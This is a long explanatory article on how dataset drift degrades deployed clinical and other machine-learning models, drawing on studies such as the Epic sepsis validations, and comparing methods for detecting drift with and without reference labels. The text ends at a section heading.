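Let x stand for a model's input, such as an X-ray image, and y for the true outcome, such as whether the image shows the finding. P(x) describes how common each kind of input is, P(y) how common each outcome is, and P(y|x) how likely an outcome is for a given input. A predictive model is an estimate of P(y|x) based on data from particular places and years.

A change in P(x) means a different mix of cases. One hospital built a model to predict which patients would miss an MRI appointment, then tested it silently on live bookings for 13 months. According to *From prediction to practice*, prostate scans made up 2–3% of appointments in the training period, 5% during the silent test and nearly 10% by the end of the project. The model's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) fell from 0.65 to 0.61. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly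 chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The model was weak from the start, and its developers attribute only part of the drop to drift.

P(y) changes when the outcome becomes rarer or more common. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* describes a model that predicts which claims insurers will refuse. Insurers refused 44.8% of claims in the first month of the test period, but 33.0% over the full year.

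A change in P(y|x) is usually the most serious kind of drift, because the relation the model learned no longer holds. Before 2020, a fever in a hospital patient was fairly good evidence of a bacterial infection. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* reports that the pandemic changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. A model still received a temperature of 39°C as the same input, but that temperature now often indicated COVID-19.

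Upstream data or equipment can change while the patients stay the same. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives clinicians a checklist for such changes, including new types of data-acquisition device. Record-keeping can change too. In the MRI project, the reason for the appointment was "None Given" in about 13–15% of bookings from 2015 to 2019 but only 5–6% by the end, presumably because staff had started to fill in the field. That feature was the model's most predictive input.

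Finally, people can start to use a system differently. The tool for rating manufacturing deviations was trained on a sterile site, and it failed for this reason when the company applied it to a packaging site. Using a model can also change the outcomes it predicts. For example, doctors may treat a patient because of an alert and so prevent the event the model predicted.

These types overlap, and Bayes' rule shows why:

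P(y|x) = P(x|y) × P(y) / P(x)

P(x|y) describes what cases with and without the finding look like. If P(y) changes and P(x|y) doesn't, then P(y|x) must change. In the X-ray example, the images of diseased and healthy lungs looked the same after the lung clinic closed, but the chance that an alert was correct rose from 32% to 50%. Asking what happened at the hospital is therefore often more useful than arguing about which type of drift it was.

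### Why a change in prevalence alters the share of correct alerts

Prevalence is the share of cases that have the condition, and the share of alerts that are correct depends on it:

share correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

*TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a heart-disease screening test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 87.5%, used on a group of 1,000 people, 200 of whom have the disease. The first row of the table shows the paper's result, and the other rows apply the same test to groups where the disease is rarer.

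| People with the disease, per 1,000 | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 100 | 62% |
| 100 | 80 | 113 | 42% |
| 50 | 40 | 119 | 25% |
| 20 | 16 | 123 | 12% |

When the disease becomes four times rarer, correct alerts fall in proportion, while false alerts rise slightly because there are more healthy people to flag by mistake. The share of alerts that are correct falls from three in five to one in four. The total number of alerts falls from 260 to 159, so a manager who watches only alert volume could think the system had improved. The test also misses fewer people, 10 instead of 40. The danger is that staff may stop taking the alerts seriously.

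The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. This is true only if P(x|y) stays fixed, but it often changes. For example, if the disease becomes rarer because doctors catch severe cases earlier, the remaining cases will be milder and the test may miss more of them.

Changes in prevalence can also distort the figures that people use to detect drift. For the insurance model, the developers reported the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which summarises the share of correct alerts across all possible thresholds. It was 0.881 for the first month and 0.777 for the full year. The drop looks sharp partly because random guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the prevalence, and prevalence fell from 0.448 to 0.330. AUROC, which doesn't depend on prevalence, fell by only 0.035.

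### Gradual, sudden and seasonal change

The rise in prostate scans happened gradually over several years, whereas a new scanner or a pandemic can change a model's inputs within days or weeks. Seasonal change, such as winter flu, comes and goes each year, so a hospital that compares its model's results in January with those from July may mistake a seasonal dip for a lasting decline.

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) found that a model can fail at a different speed from the one at which its data change. They applied four standard types of model to 32 datasets, chosen because the target values contained no abrupt changes. For each of the 128 model-dataset pairs, they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each time, they trained the model on one year of data, tested it at a random later date, and divided its mean squared error on that date by its error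 at the start of deployment. A ratio above 1 meant the model had got worse.

Performance degraded in 91% of the pairs of model and dataset. Some models declined slowly. One neural network was accurate for a year and then deteriorated quickly, while a simpler linear model stayed accurate on the same data. In other cases the typical error barely changed, but the gap between good and bad predictions widened. One weather model's error hardly changed for several years despite strong seasons, probably because a year of training data contains every season.

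The study behind the 91% figure is good evidence that a model can deteriorate when its data look stable, but it doesn't show that nine in ten clinical models will. Fifteen of its datasets were about flight delays, 11 about share prices and two about the weather. The four from healthcare were about waiting times, not diagnosis. The simulations also left every model without retraining, which few airlines or traders would do.

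### The Epic sepsis model

Writers on drift most often cite the case of a model for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the model in 2018 to warn staff of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The first version had static coefficients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so it could not adapt to a hospital's own patients. Mayo Clinic Platform's *lessons learned from misaligned algorithms* (2022) reports that Epic put the model's AUROC at 0.76 to 0.83.

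In 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, covering almost 40,000 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. According to DHInsights' summary, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, rarely found one that staff hadn't already flagged, and often raised false alarms.

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the same hospital paused the alerts because nurses reported getting too many. Finlayson and colleagues treat this as a case of dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it meets in use. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the periods three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Patient numbers fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, as hospitals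 cancelled planned surgery, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363.

Cancelled surgery can't explain all of this. Even if none of the patients who stayed away would have triggered an alert, there would still have been 953 alerts a day, for 14% of the remaining patients rather than the actual 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from a change in the patients who remained or in the data about them. The researchers point out that these patients were sicker on average.

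But the study did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Many of the extra ones may have been, given how ill the patients were. Even correct alerts could have been of little use, because hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis. Mayo Clinic Platform cites a separate analysis by the news site STAT, which found that the model's predictive value fell significantly as the pandemic changed the patient population. The alert counts show a sudden change in inputs and a much heavier workload when nurses had little time to spare, but they do not show that any patient was harmed.

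### Drift, or a model that never worked there?

Accounts of the Epic model often treat its two failures as one. The Michigan validation used data from 2018 and 2019, so the pandemic can't have caused the misses it found, but DHInsights presents the validation as an example of dataset shift and attributes that shift to the pandemic. A model can only drift from a level it once reached at that site, and there is no sign that this one ever reached its advertised level in Michigan. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs at other sites ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

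The distinction affects who is at fault. If a model never worked at a hospital, the provider's claims were too broad or the hospital bought it without testing it. If it worked at first and then declined, fault depends on who should have noticed.

The developers of the insurance model measured the two effects separately. When they tested it on later claims, mostly from healthcare providers that were also in the training data, its PR-AUC was 0.777. When they tested it on 24 of the 123 providers that they had left out of training, it was 0.677. A new practice should expect the lower figure from the first day. The loss can be larger in medicine. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, an appraisal of models that predict antimicrobial resistance, describes one whose AUROC fell from above 0.93 to about 0.77 on external data.

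Epic's second version, released in 2022, addresses this problem by training on each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while the old version, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The data came from immediately after each site adopted the new version, so the differences between sites aren't drift.

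Those differences are still large. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to raise an alert at a score of 14 out of 100, and another at 37. If the first site had copied the second one's threshold, it would have missed more cases than it intended, and someone might later have mistaken those misses for the effect of drift. Even with the right threshold at each site, between 74% and 87% of alerts were false. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

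Many hospitals have no baseline for detecting drift. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that only half of the devices it examined had a reported clinical performance study when the FDA approved them. For a quarter, the documents stated that no such study had been done. If a hospital buys a device without a study and first measures its performance in the second year, it can't tell whether poor performance is a decline or was there from the start.

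### What has happened to clinical models in use

The most direct recent evidence is *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026), a study of four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation over 18 to 24 months. AUROC fell in all four, although nobody changed the models, their thresholds or their intended use in that time.

| System | Validation | First six months | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
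| Deterioration of ward patients | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Diagnostic support in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Risk of an adverse outcome, from CT and MR scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

Of the four drops, only the outpatient system's is small enough to be chance. The models' predicted probabilities also became less reliable, often before AUROC changed much. Some decline from validation is expected because hospitals deploy the models that happened to do well in testing, but this selection can't explain why performance kept falling after the first six months.

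Kopanitsa also looked for the cause of the decline, which was only weakly and inconsistently associated with changes in patients' demographics but much more strongly associated with missing inputs and late data. For the two systems that monitored acutely ill patients, missing data increased most among recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and forms that staff had yet to complete. If a ward starts to enter its 6 a.m. observations at 8 a.m., a model that runs at 7 a.m. will use the previous evening's numbers, even though the mix of patients has not changed.

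This is an observational study by one author at one organisation, and nobody else can check the systems because they are anonymous. The associations don't prove that missing data caused the decline. The result should still worry hospitals that think of drift mainly as a change in their patients, because they may be monitoring the wrong thing.

Other studies express the loss in terms a clinician could use. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* compares how a sepsis model from 2008–2010 performed in its own period and on intensive-care patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients in the later group, of whom about 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than in its own period. At that rate, an intensive-care unit with 2,000 admissions a year would have about 20 extra missed cases and 140 extra false alarms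 annually.

Not every model declines like this. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* describes models of intensive-care mortality in Hong Kong, trained on data from each year between 2008 and 2017 and all tested on patients from 2018. The model trained on ten-year-old data still had an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.88 for the most recent one, and the model trained on 2013 data did best. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports a modest but statistically significant fall in AUROC for a model of death after surgery. These models may have declined less because they predict death, which hospitals record in much the same way every year, whereas a diagnosis of sepsis depends on which tests doctors order and what they write down.

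However, a model can get worse even when its AUROC is stable. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that used emergency triage data from 2016 and 2017 to predict who would need a bed. Over the next six years, its average AUROC was slightly higher than in training (0.875 against 0.860), but its average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The 0.04 was measured on the training data, so it was bound to be low, but an error of seven beds a day would still matter to whoever staffs them. Most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022, so a hospital that checked only at the start and the end could have missed the worst of it.

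### Cases outside medicine

Documented cases from finance and manufacturing are harder to find. Banks keep their monitoring results internal and have little reason to publish their failures. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) illustrates drift with synthetic data and with a hypothetical hedge fund whose supplier changes a model the fund depends on. The closest real event it discusses involved investment funds and predates modern AI.

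In August 2007, one or more large funds that traded shares by statistical rules had to sell their holdings quickly. The sales moved prices, and many other funds with similar positions lost money, although they had no formal connection with the sellers. Signals that used to indicate a profitable trade now preceded a loss, so P(y|x), in the notation used above, had changed. No check on a single fund's model could have found the cause, which was the number of other funds following similar rules. A similar change could affect a bank's credit model if competitors tightened their lending and their rejected applicants came to the bank instead.

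The consultant's account of the deviation tool describes a real but anonymous manufacturing case. *A Systematic Approach for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Models in Industrial Settings* reports laboratory tests in which researchers swapped some of the readings in industrial sensor data. In the harshest test, three types of neural network lost about 3% to 5% of their accuracy on average, and two others lost around 10%. Because the researchers introduced these disturbances deliberately, the results show how much a faulty sensor could affect a model, but not how often that happens.

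### Recalls and adverse-event reports

Two recent studies examined AI devices on the FDA's list, and neither identifies drift as a cause of recalls. If drift often injured patients, one might expect it to appear in recall records.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 devices accounted for 182 recalls. Manufacturers attributed 109 of these recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, the category in which drift would most likely appear. But 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices that the FDA clears by the same route. A slow decline would usually take longer to notice, so the early recalls suggest that many of these devices were faulty from the start.

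*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. The study also searched the FDA's database of adverse events and manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. Among recalled devices, the most common problems were with how people used the device (12 devices), the software (11) and the output (10). Drift could have caused any of these. For example, if a radiologist reports that the X-ray model "missed an obvious finding", that is an output problem whether the cause is a new scanner, a flaw in the original design or chance.

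The same study found no matching report in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. The researchers matched records by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some reports. Still, if about half of the devices with a problem serious enough for a recall had no reports, the lack of reports about the other devices is weak evidence that they are safe.

Recall records are also incomplete, because Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls. If the X-ray company found that its model's performance had declined on a new scanner and sent out a retrained version as a routine update, these figures would not include the episode.

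### How common is harmful drift?

A measurable loss of performance, as distinct from harm, seems common enough within two years that a hospital should plan for it. At least three of the four systems in Kopanitsa's study declined, and so did the MRI model within about a year. The mortality models show that a large decline isn't inevitable. The choice of which models to study and publish could bias this evidence either way, since researchers may prefer to write about a decline and companies may prefer to keep quiet about one.

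Nobody can give a credible rate for harm from drift, and none of these studies traced an injury to it. Kopanitsa deliberately measured the models' performance rather than patient outcomes, and neither recall study estimates how many problems go unreported. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, almost none of the AI devices cleared by the FDA is linked to a prospective study of patient outcomes. It is hard to say how much patients lost when a device got worse without knowing whether it helped them when it was new.

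Reports of such harm are missing because it is hard to recognise in any single case. Of the 20 extra sepsis cases a year that the ageing model would miss in a unit with 2,000 admissions, doctors would recognise some without an alert. In the rest, treatment would start late, and some patients might die as a result. But sepsis killed patients in that unit before the model existed, so each death would look like one more difficult case, and no single doctor would have grounds to report a faulty device. Someone would find the excess only by comparing the unit's misses across several years.

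So the small number of reported injuries is not very reassuring, but it doesn't justify assuming widespread hidden harm either. Many clinical models only supplement what staff already do, and the Epic validation found that the model rarely caught a case that staff had not already flagged. Patients lose little when such a model gets worse, because it wasn't helping them much. The risk is greatest where staff have come to depend on a model that used to work well, as in the X-ray hospital, where nobody looks closely at most of the images the model clears.

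Providers are best placed to measure the harm because they can pool results from many customers, but hospitals often can't see those results. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025) sets out recommendations agreed by a panel of 14 experts for the European Society of Radiology. These include letting every deployer request aggregate data on how a device is performing, and having providers review those data periodically, for example every 6 to 12 months, and present them to deployers. In the society's survey, only 29% of those who work with AI devices considered themselves familiar with the EU's device regulation and its monitoring rules, which suggests that few users know what they could ask for.

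## How can drift be detected, and how soon?

An organisation can look for drift in a model's inputs and outputs, in its performance against reference labels, or in an estimate of performance that doesn't need labels. Inputs and outputs are available within seconds, but they show only that something has changed. Reference labels show whether the model has got worse, but collecting enough of them can take weeks, even in a busy hospital. Estimates without labels are quick, but they can fail under the changes a hospital most needs to notice.

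### Watching inputs and outputs

The population stability index (PSI), long a standard tool in credit scoring, compares current data with data from a reference period. An analyst sorts the reference values, such as last year's model scores, into bins and records the share p in each. The analyst then finds the share q of current values in each bin and adds up one term per bin:

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

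A bin adds nothing if its share is unchanged, and a positive amount if its share rises or falls. Suppose the scores in the X-ray hospital shift upwards.

| Score | Reference share (p) | Current share (q) | (p − q) × ln(p / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 60% | 0.015 |
| Middling | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| High | 10% | 15% | 0.020 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.047 |

The usual alert level is 0.1, and *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) uses 0.2 as the standard industry setting. The hospital would therefore get no alert, although its high-scoring images have risen from 100 to 150 a day.

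The index measures the size of a change, but a two-sample test is needed to assess whether chance could explain it. If the reference shares are exact, a chi-squared test on one day's 1,000 images gives a probability of less than one in a billion that so large a difference would arise by chance. With the same shares in a batch of 50 images, the probability is 27%. A large hospital can therefore get significant results from trivial changes, while a small clinic can miss substantial ones.

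Other two-sample tests avoid bins or handle many inputs together. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two datasets. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how similar cases are within each dataset with how similar they are across the two datasets. In adversarial validation, an analyst trains a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and takes success as a sign of drift.

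Singh ran five detectors on census data for 30 simulated days with no drift. PSI gave false alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 12 days with batches of 150, and on fewer than two with batches of 200. Sampling noise explains much of this, because with ten bins and no drift, PSI averages roughly nine divided by the batch size, or 0.18 for a batch of 50. The KS test averaged fewer than 0.5 days with false alarms out of 30, and it detected the largest shifts on up to 90% of the days they affected. MMD gave few false alarms but missed nearly all the real changes.

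These results favour the KS test partly because Singh changed only one input, people's ages, and KS examines inputs one at a time. The experiment doesn't support Singh's claim that a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when many tests are run, substantially reduced false alarms. The detailed results show identical counts with and without it.

### When an alarm does not mean worse performance

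Two earlier changes at the X-ray hospital show how poorly output monitoring can track accuracy. When the lung clinic closed, alerts rose by 40 a day, although the model was no worse. When a new scanner doubled the model's misses, alerts fell only from 140 a day to 135. That drop is smaller than the normal chance variation in the daily count, which has a standard deviation of about nine. The same drop would also occur if 44 patients had the finding instead of 50.

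In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) detected real drift without a measurable loss in a chest X-ray model's performance. They studied 239,235 X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A detector that combined image features with the model's outputs signalled drift in the first wave, with some delay, but the model's AUROC, averaged over 14 findings, hardly changed.

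The researchers conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift, and recommend monitoring inputs to decide when to retest. But a hospital that took this alarm as proof of a failing model would have been wrong, at least about average performance. Averages can still hide problems. In simulated shifts, results for individual findings changed more than the averages did, and a performance check doesn't count it as an error when a model misses a new disease that isn't on its list.

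Detection also depended heavily on the number of images. When the researchers increased the share of male patients, a sample of 500 images never produced a significant result, but a sample of 4,000 did once the increase reached 40%. The X-ray hospital takes 4,000 images in four days, but a clinic that takes 40 a day would need more than three months. The type of patient mattered too, for reasons the researchers could not explain. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 triggered the detector, but for patients over 65 it took a 30% increase.

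Drift alarms sometimes accompany worse performance. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports on monitoring a model that predicted death within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. A detector that applied MMD to the model's outputs signalled drift after one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with nervous-system diseases after the BNP change, and by 0.16 for those with digestive diseases after the D-dimer change.

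The same detector found no shift when two hospitals upgraded their troponin test for heart damage. It also found none when the researchers compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but a rolling 14-day window revealed one in April 2020. The researchers had chosen these events because they might harm performance, so alarms and harm probably coincided more often than they would in routine monitoring.

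### The FAMOS study

The Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS) is a platform that monitors other companies' AI products without reference labels. Newton's Tree, the company behind it, took part in the AI Airlock, a programme in which the UK medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, tries out ways to regulate medical AI. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Newton's Tree, tested the platform on archived chest X-rays at two National Health Service (NHS) trusts. They ran two commercial AI products on 898 images at one trust and 564 at the other.

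To monitor inputs, FAMOS converts each image into a list of numbers and calculates Hotelling's T², a measure of how far the image lies from the average. It flagged 78 of the 898 images, mostly because of poor positioning, implants or artefacts. These flags are useful for quality control, but they aren't evidence of drift, because the researchers set the threshold slightly above the 90th percentile of the same images. The method was therefore bound to flag just under a tenth of them.

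To monitor outputs, the researchers compared each product's positive results with the number expected from patients' age and sex. They found apparent drift in three findings for one product and one for the other. They did not correct for the number of charts they examined, and they acknowledge that some of these signals may be due to chance. They designed the charts to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive result, but the new scanner in the X-ray hospital would lower the odds of an alert by only about 4%.

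FAMOS also tracks how often readers accept the AI's output. Four readers at each trust reviewed 180 images apiece over three months. Agreement with the AI was stable at one trust, but at the other the fitted trend rose from about 70% to 83% over ten sessions. No reader crossed the limits on their individual chart. The MHRA's account of the work, MedRegs' *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025), presents such monitoring as able to detect over-reliance on AI. The published study's more cautious interpretation is right, because without reference labels nobody can tell whether the readers had stopped checking or had learned to trust reliable outputs.

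The study shows that a hospital can run such monitoring, with results on a dashboard about 20 seconds after an image arrives. It wasn't designed to test whether the signals change when accuracy does. The platform kept raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted the second trust's data too late to analyse any of its inputs or outputs.

### Estimating performance without labels

Some methods try to estimate accuracy itself from unlabelled data. Importance weighting starts from old cases with known answers and gives more weight to the types that have become more common. Suppose the X-ray model catches 92% of findings on images from fixed machines and 82% on those from portable ones. With 80% of images from fixed machines, overall sensitivity is 90%. If the split becomes half and half, and the finding is equally common on both, the method correctly estimates sensitivity at 87% without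 new labels.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that such estimates commonly assume the mix of inputs may change but the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(y|x), does not. COVID-19 broke this assumption by changing what a fever meant, so reweighting data from earlier patients would have missed the problem. Importance weighting also needs past examples of every kind of input that now matters. If the hospital buys a scanner unlike any in its labelled data, it has no relevant examples to reweight.

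Another group of methods relies on the model's stated confidence. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) compares several of them.

| Method | How it estimates accuracy | What must stay true |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Reweights old labelled cases to match the current mix | P(y\|x) is unchanged, and the old data cover the new inputs |
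| Average confidence | Takes the mean confidence in the predicted answers | Confidence is calibrated on current data |
| Difference of confidence | Uses the change in confidence between old and new data to estimate the loss of accuracy | Accuracy and confidence fall together |
| Average threshold confidence | Sets a confidence threshold on labelled data, then counts the share of new cases above it | The link between confidence and correctness is unchanged |

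Accuracy is a poor measure for a rare finding, because a model that cleared every image in the X-ray hospital would be 95% accurate. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) therefore extends confidence-based methods to sensitivity, precision and other measures. Its framework, MOVAL, adjusts confidence separately for each class so that a common class does not distort estimates for a rare one. An ensemble of several confidence scores gave the most robust and accurate estimates.

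In the X-ray example, if scores are calibrated, adding up the probabilities of disease for the 860 cleared images gives the expected number of misses, which is five. But if the new scanner makes some diseased lungs look healthy and the model gives them very low scores, the sum could stay near five while the true number of misses rises to ten. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports that calibrated models frequently give unreliable confidence when the input mix changes, even if P(y|x) stays fixed.

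These estimates are most useful between rounds of labelling, particularly when the hospital knows its mix of patients or machines has changed. They can't replace the labels, because no calculation on unlabelled images can reveal that their meaning has changed. The method in the 2025 paper on incremental monitoring still uses some labels, combining its estimate with active labelling, in which people label selected cases.

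### How long it takes with labels

Suppose radiologists at the X-ray hospital read 100 randomly chosen images a day, whether or not the model raised an alert. About five of these will show the finding, and the hospital records how many of the five the model caught. It wants to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. For a single one-sided test, the usual approximation gives the number of true cases it needs:

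n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The value 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate, and 0.842 sets the chance of detection. At five cases a day, the hospital needs about 14 days. In that time the model misses about 70 more patients than it would have at its old sensitivity, although the audit would find about seven of them.

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | True cases needed | Days | Extra missed cases |
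|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 252 | 50 | 126 |
| 80% | 69 | 14 | 70 |
| 70% | 20 | 4 | 40 |

The smallest fall leads to the most extra misses before detection, because halving the fall halves the daily harm but more than triples the time to detection. A manager who sets up monitoring only to catch a dramatic failure may therefore overlook drift that does more damage in total.

A better model can take longer to check. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which systems tuned to report normal X-rays without a radiologist had sensitivities above 99%. If sensitivity fell from 99% to 98%, misses would double, as in the example, but the test would need about 790 true cases, which the same audit would take more than five months to find.

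### Looking more than once

The 14-day figure assumes that the hospital runs one test, that it knows the old sensitivity exactly, and that the scanner arrives on the day the test begins. In practice the hospital must test repeatedly, and if it ran a new 5% test every 14 days for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 74%. To keep that chance to 5% over the year, each test would need about 131 cases, or 26 days, and a fall in sensitivity that began midway through a test could take longer to detect.

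A control chart can detect drift without waiting for a full block of cases. One type, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, keeps a running total that starts at zero and never goes below it. To look for a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, the hospital adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.69, for each case the model misses and subtracts ln(0.9/0.8), or 0.12, for each case it catches. About six catches cancel one miss, so the total keeps returning to zero at 90% sensitivity but tends to climb at 80%. The hospital investigates when the total crosses a set limit.

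The chart's limit determines how long it takes to signal the fall. If the hospital accepts one false alarm a year on average, the delay will average about 15 days. If it accepts only one every 20 years, the delay will be about 28 days and the model will miss some 140 extra cases. The hospital is choosing between staff time and patient safety, so it shouldn't leave the decision to a software default.

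*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) presents sequential tests that allow continuous monitoring, with a formal guarantee that repeated checks do not increase the false-alarm rate. The tests do not raise an alarm for shifts that leave performance roughly unchanged, and they work when labels arrive late or in batches. In outline, the monitor keeps a lower bound on the model's current error rate that remains valid however often someone checks it. It raises an alarm when that bound exceeds the original error rate by more than the organisation's chosen tolerance.

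*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that supplements scarce human labels with synthetic ones. A second model could label all 1,000 of the hospital's daily images, and the 100 that radiologists also read would show how much to correct the synthetic labels. The false-alarm guarantee holds even if the second model is inaccurate, but detection is then little faster and can still take weeks.

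Automatic detectors without such guarantees can perform badly. *What Changed?* (2026) used simulated data to compare detectors that watch a model's errors, and required that they give no false alarms when nothing had changed. Two of them, DDM and EDDM, gave false alarms at every setting tried. Page–Hinkley met the requirement only at a threshold that made it miss every change in one set of simulations, and ADWIN missed 60% of those changes. The detectors that met the requirement also signalled when only the mix of inputs had changed, which could lead a firm to retrain a model even though the relationship it had learned still held.

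A detector's published results also depend on how researchers score it. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts the first alarm within a set window after the change as a true detection, later alarms in that window as repeats, and alarms outside it as false. With a 30-day window, a first alarm on day 29 at the X-ray hospital would count as a true detection, even though there would already have been 145 extra misses.

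### How labels can mislead

All of these calculations assume that the reference label is correct and immediately available. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, concludes that performance tracking is better suited to periodic audits than to real-time use because it needs labels. If the X-ray hospital had to wait 30 days for a CT scan to confirm each finding, the 14-day test would end on day 44, after about 220 extra misses. A bank that predicts whether borrowers will default within a year must wait a year for the full results, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

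A model can also influence the labels used to test it. A joint statement from five radiology societies, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, suggests comparing a model's output with the radiologist's final report where possible, as a substitute for measuring accuracy directly. This takes little extra work because the reports already exist, but a radiologist who has seen the model's output may repeat its mistake.

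Suppose that happens with half of the model's misses, and the final reports record those patients as healthy. Before the new scanner arrives, the reports show 45 catches and 2.5 misses a day, for an apparent sensitivity of 95%. Afterwards they show 40 catches and 5 misses, or 89%. A hospital that expected 90% would see nothing wrong, although true sensitivity had fallen to 80%. Apparent sensitivity would be even higher if the radiologists trusted the model more.

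The third problem affects models that predict events doctors can prevent. If 100 patients each have a 60% risk of septic shock and antibiotics halve that risk, about 30 will develop it. The model's forecast of 60 cases would have been right without the antibiotics, but it now looks twice as high as it should be. A provider that retrained the model on these results could teach it that such patients are safe.

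Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, studied whether hospitals could monitor an algorithm using only untreated patients, whose outcomes its alerts haven't changed. These patients mostly have low predicted risks, so the algorithm's overall error rate among them can mislead. The researchers, from the University of California, San Francisco, and the FDA, showed that monitoring can still be valid if it compares outcomes among patients with similar predicted risks. It also requires either that treatment decisions depend only on the prediction and other recorded facts, or that any bias from unrecorded facts stays constant over time.

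The second condition could fail just when a hospital needs it to hold. If doctors suspect that the model has got worse and start to rely more on their own judgement, the bias changes along with the model, which delayed detection in the team's simulations. Too much trust in the model could also delay detection. When the model had deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients and doctors treated nearly everyone it rated above 50%, few of the patients who could reveal the problem were left untreated.

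The team's CUSUM chart did work on real records, where it signalled a loss of calibration during the COVID-19 pandemic in a fixed model of nausea after surgery. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes the same difficulty for a model of hospital readmission, where high-risk patients get more follow-up care. It argues that an organisation must first decide which causal question it wants to answer, because that determines whether ordinary records are enough or it needs data from a deliberate intervention.

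### Blinded random audits

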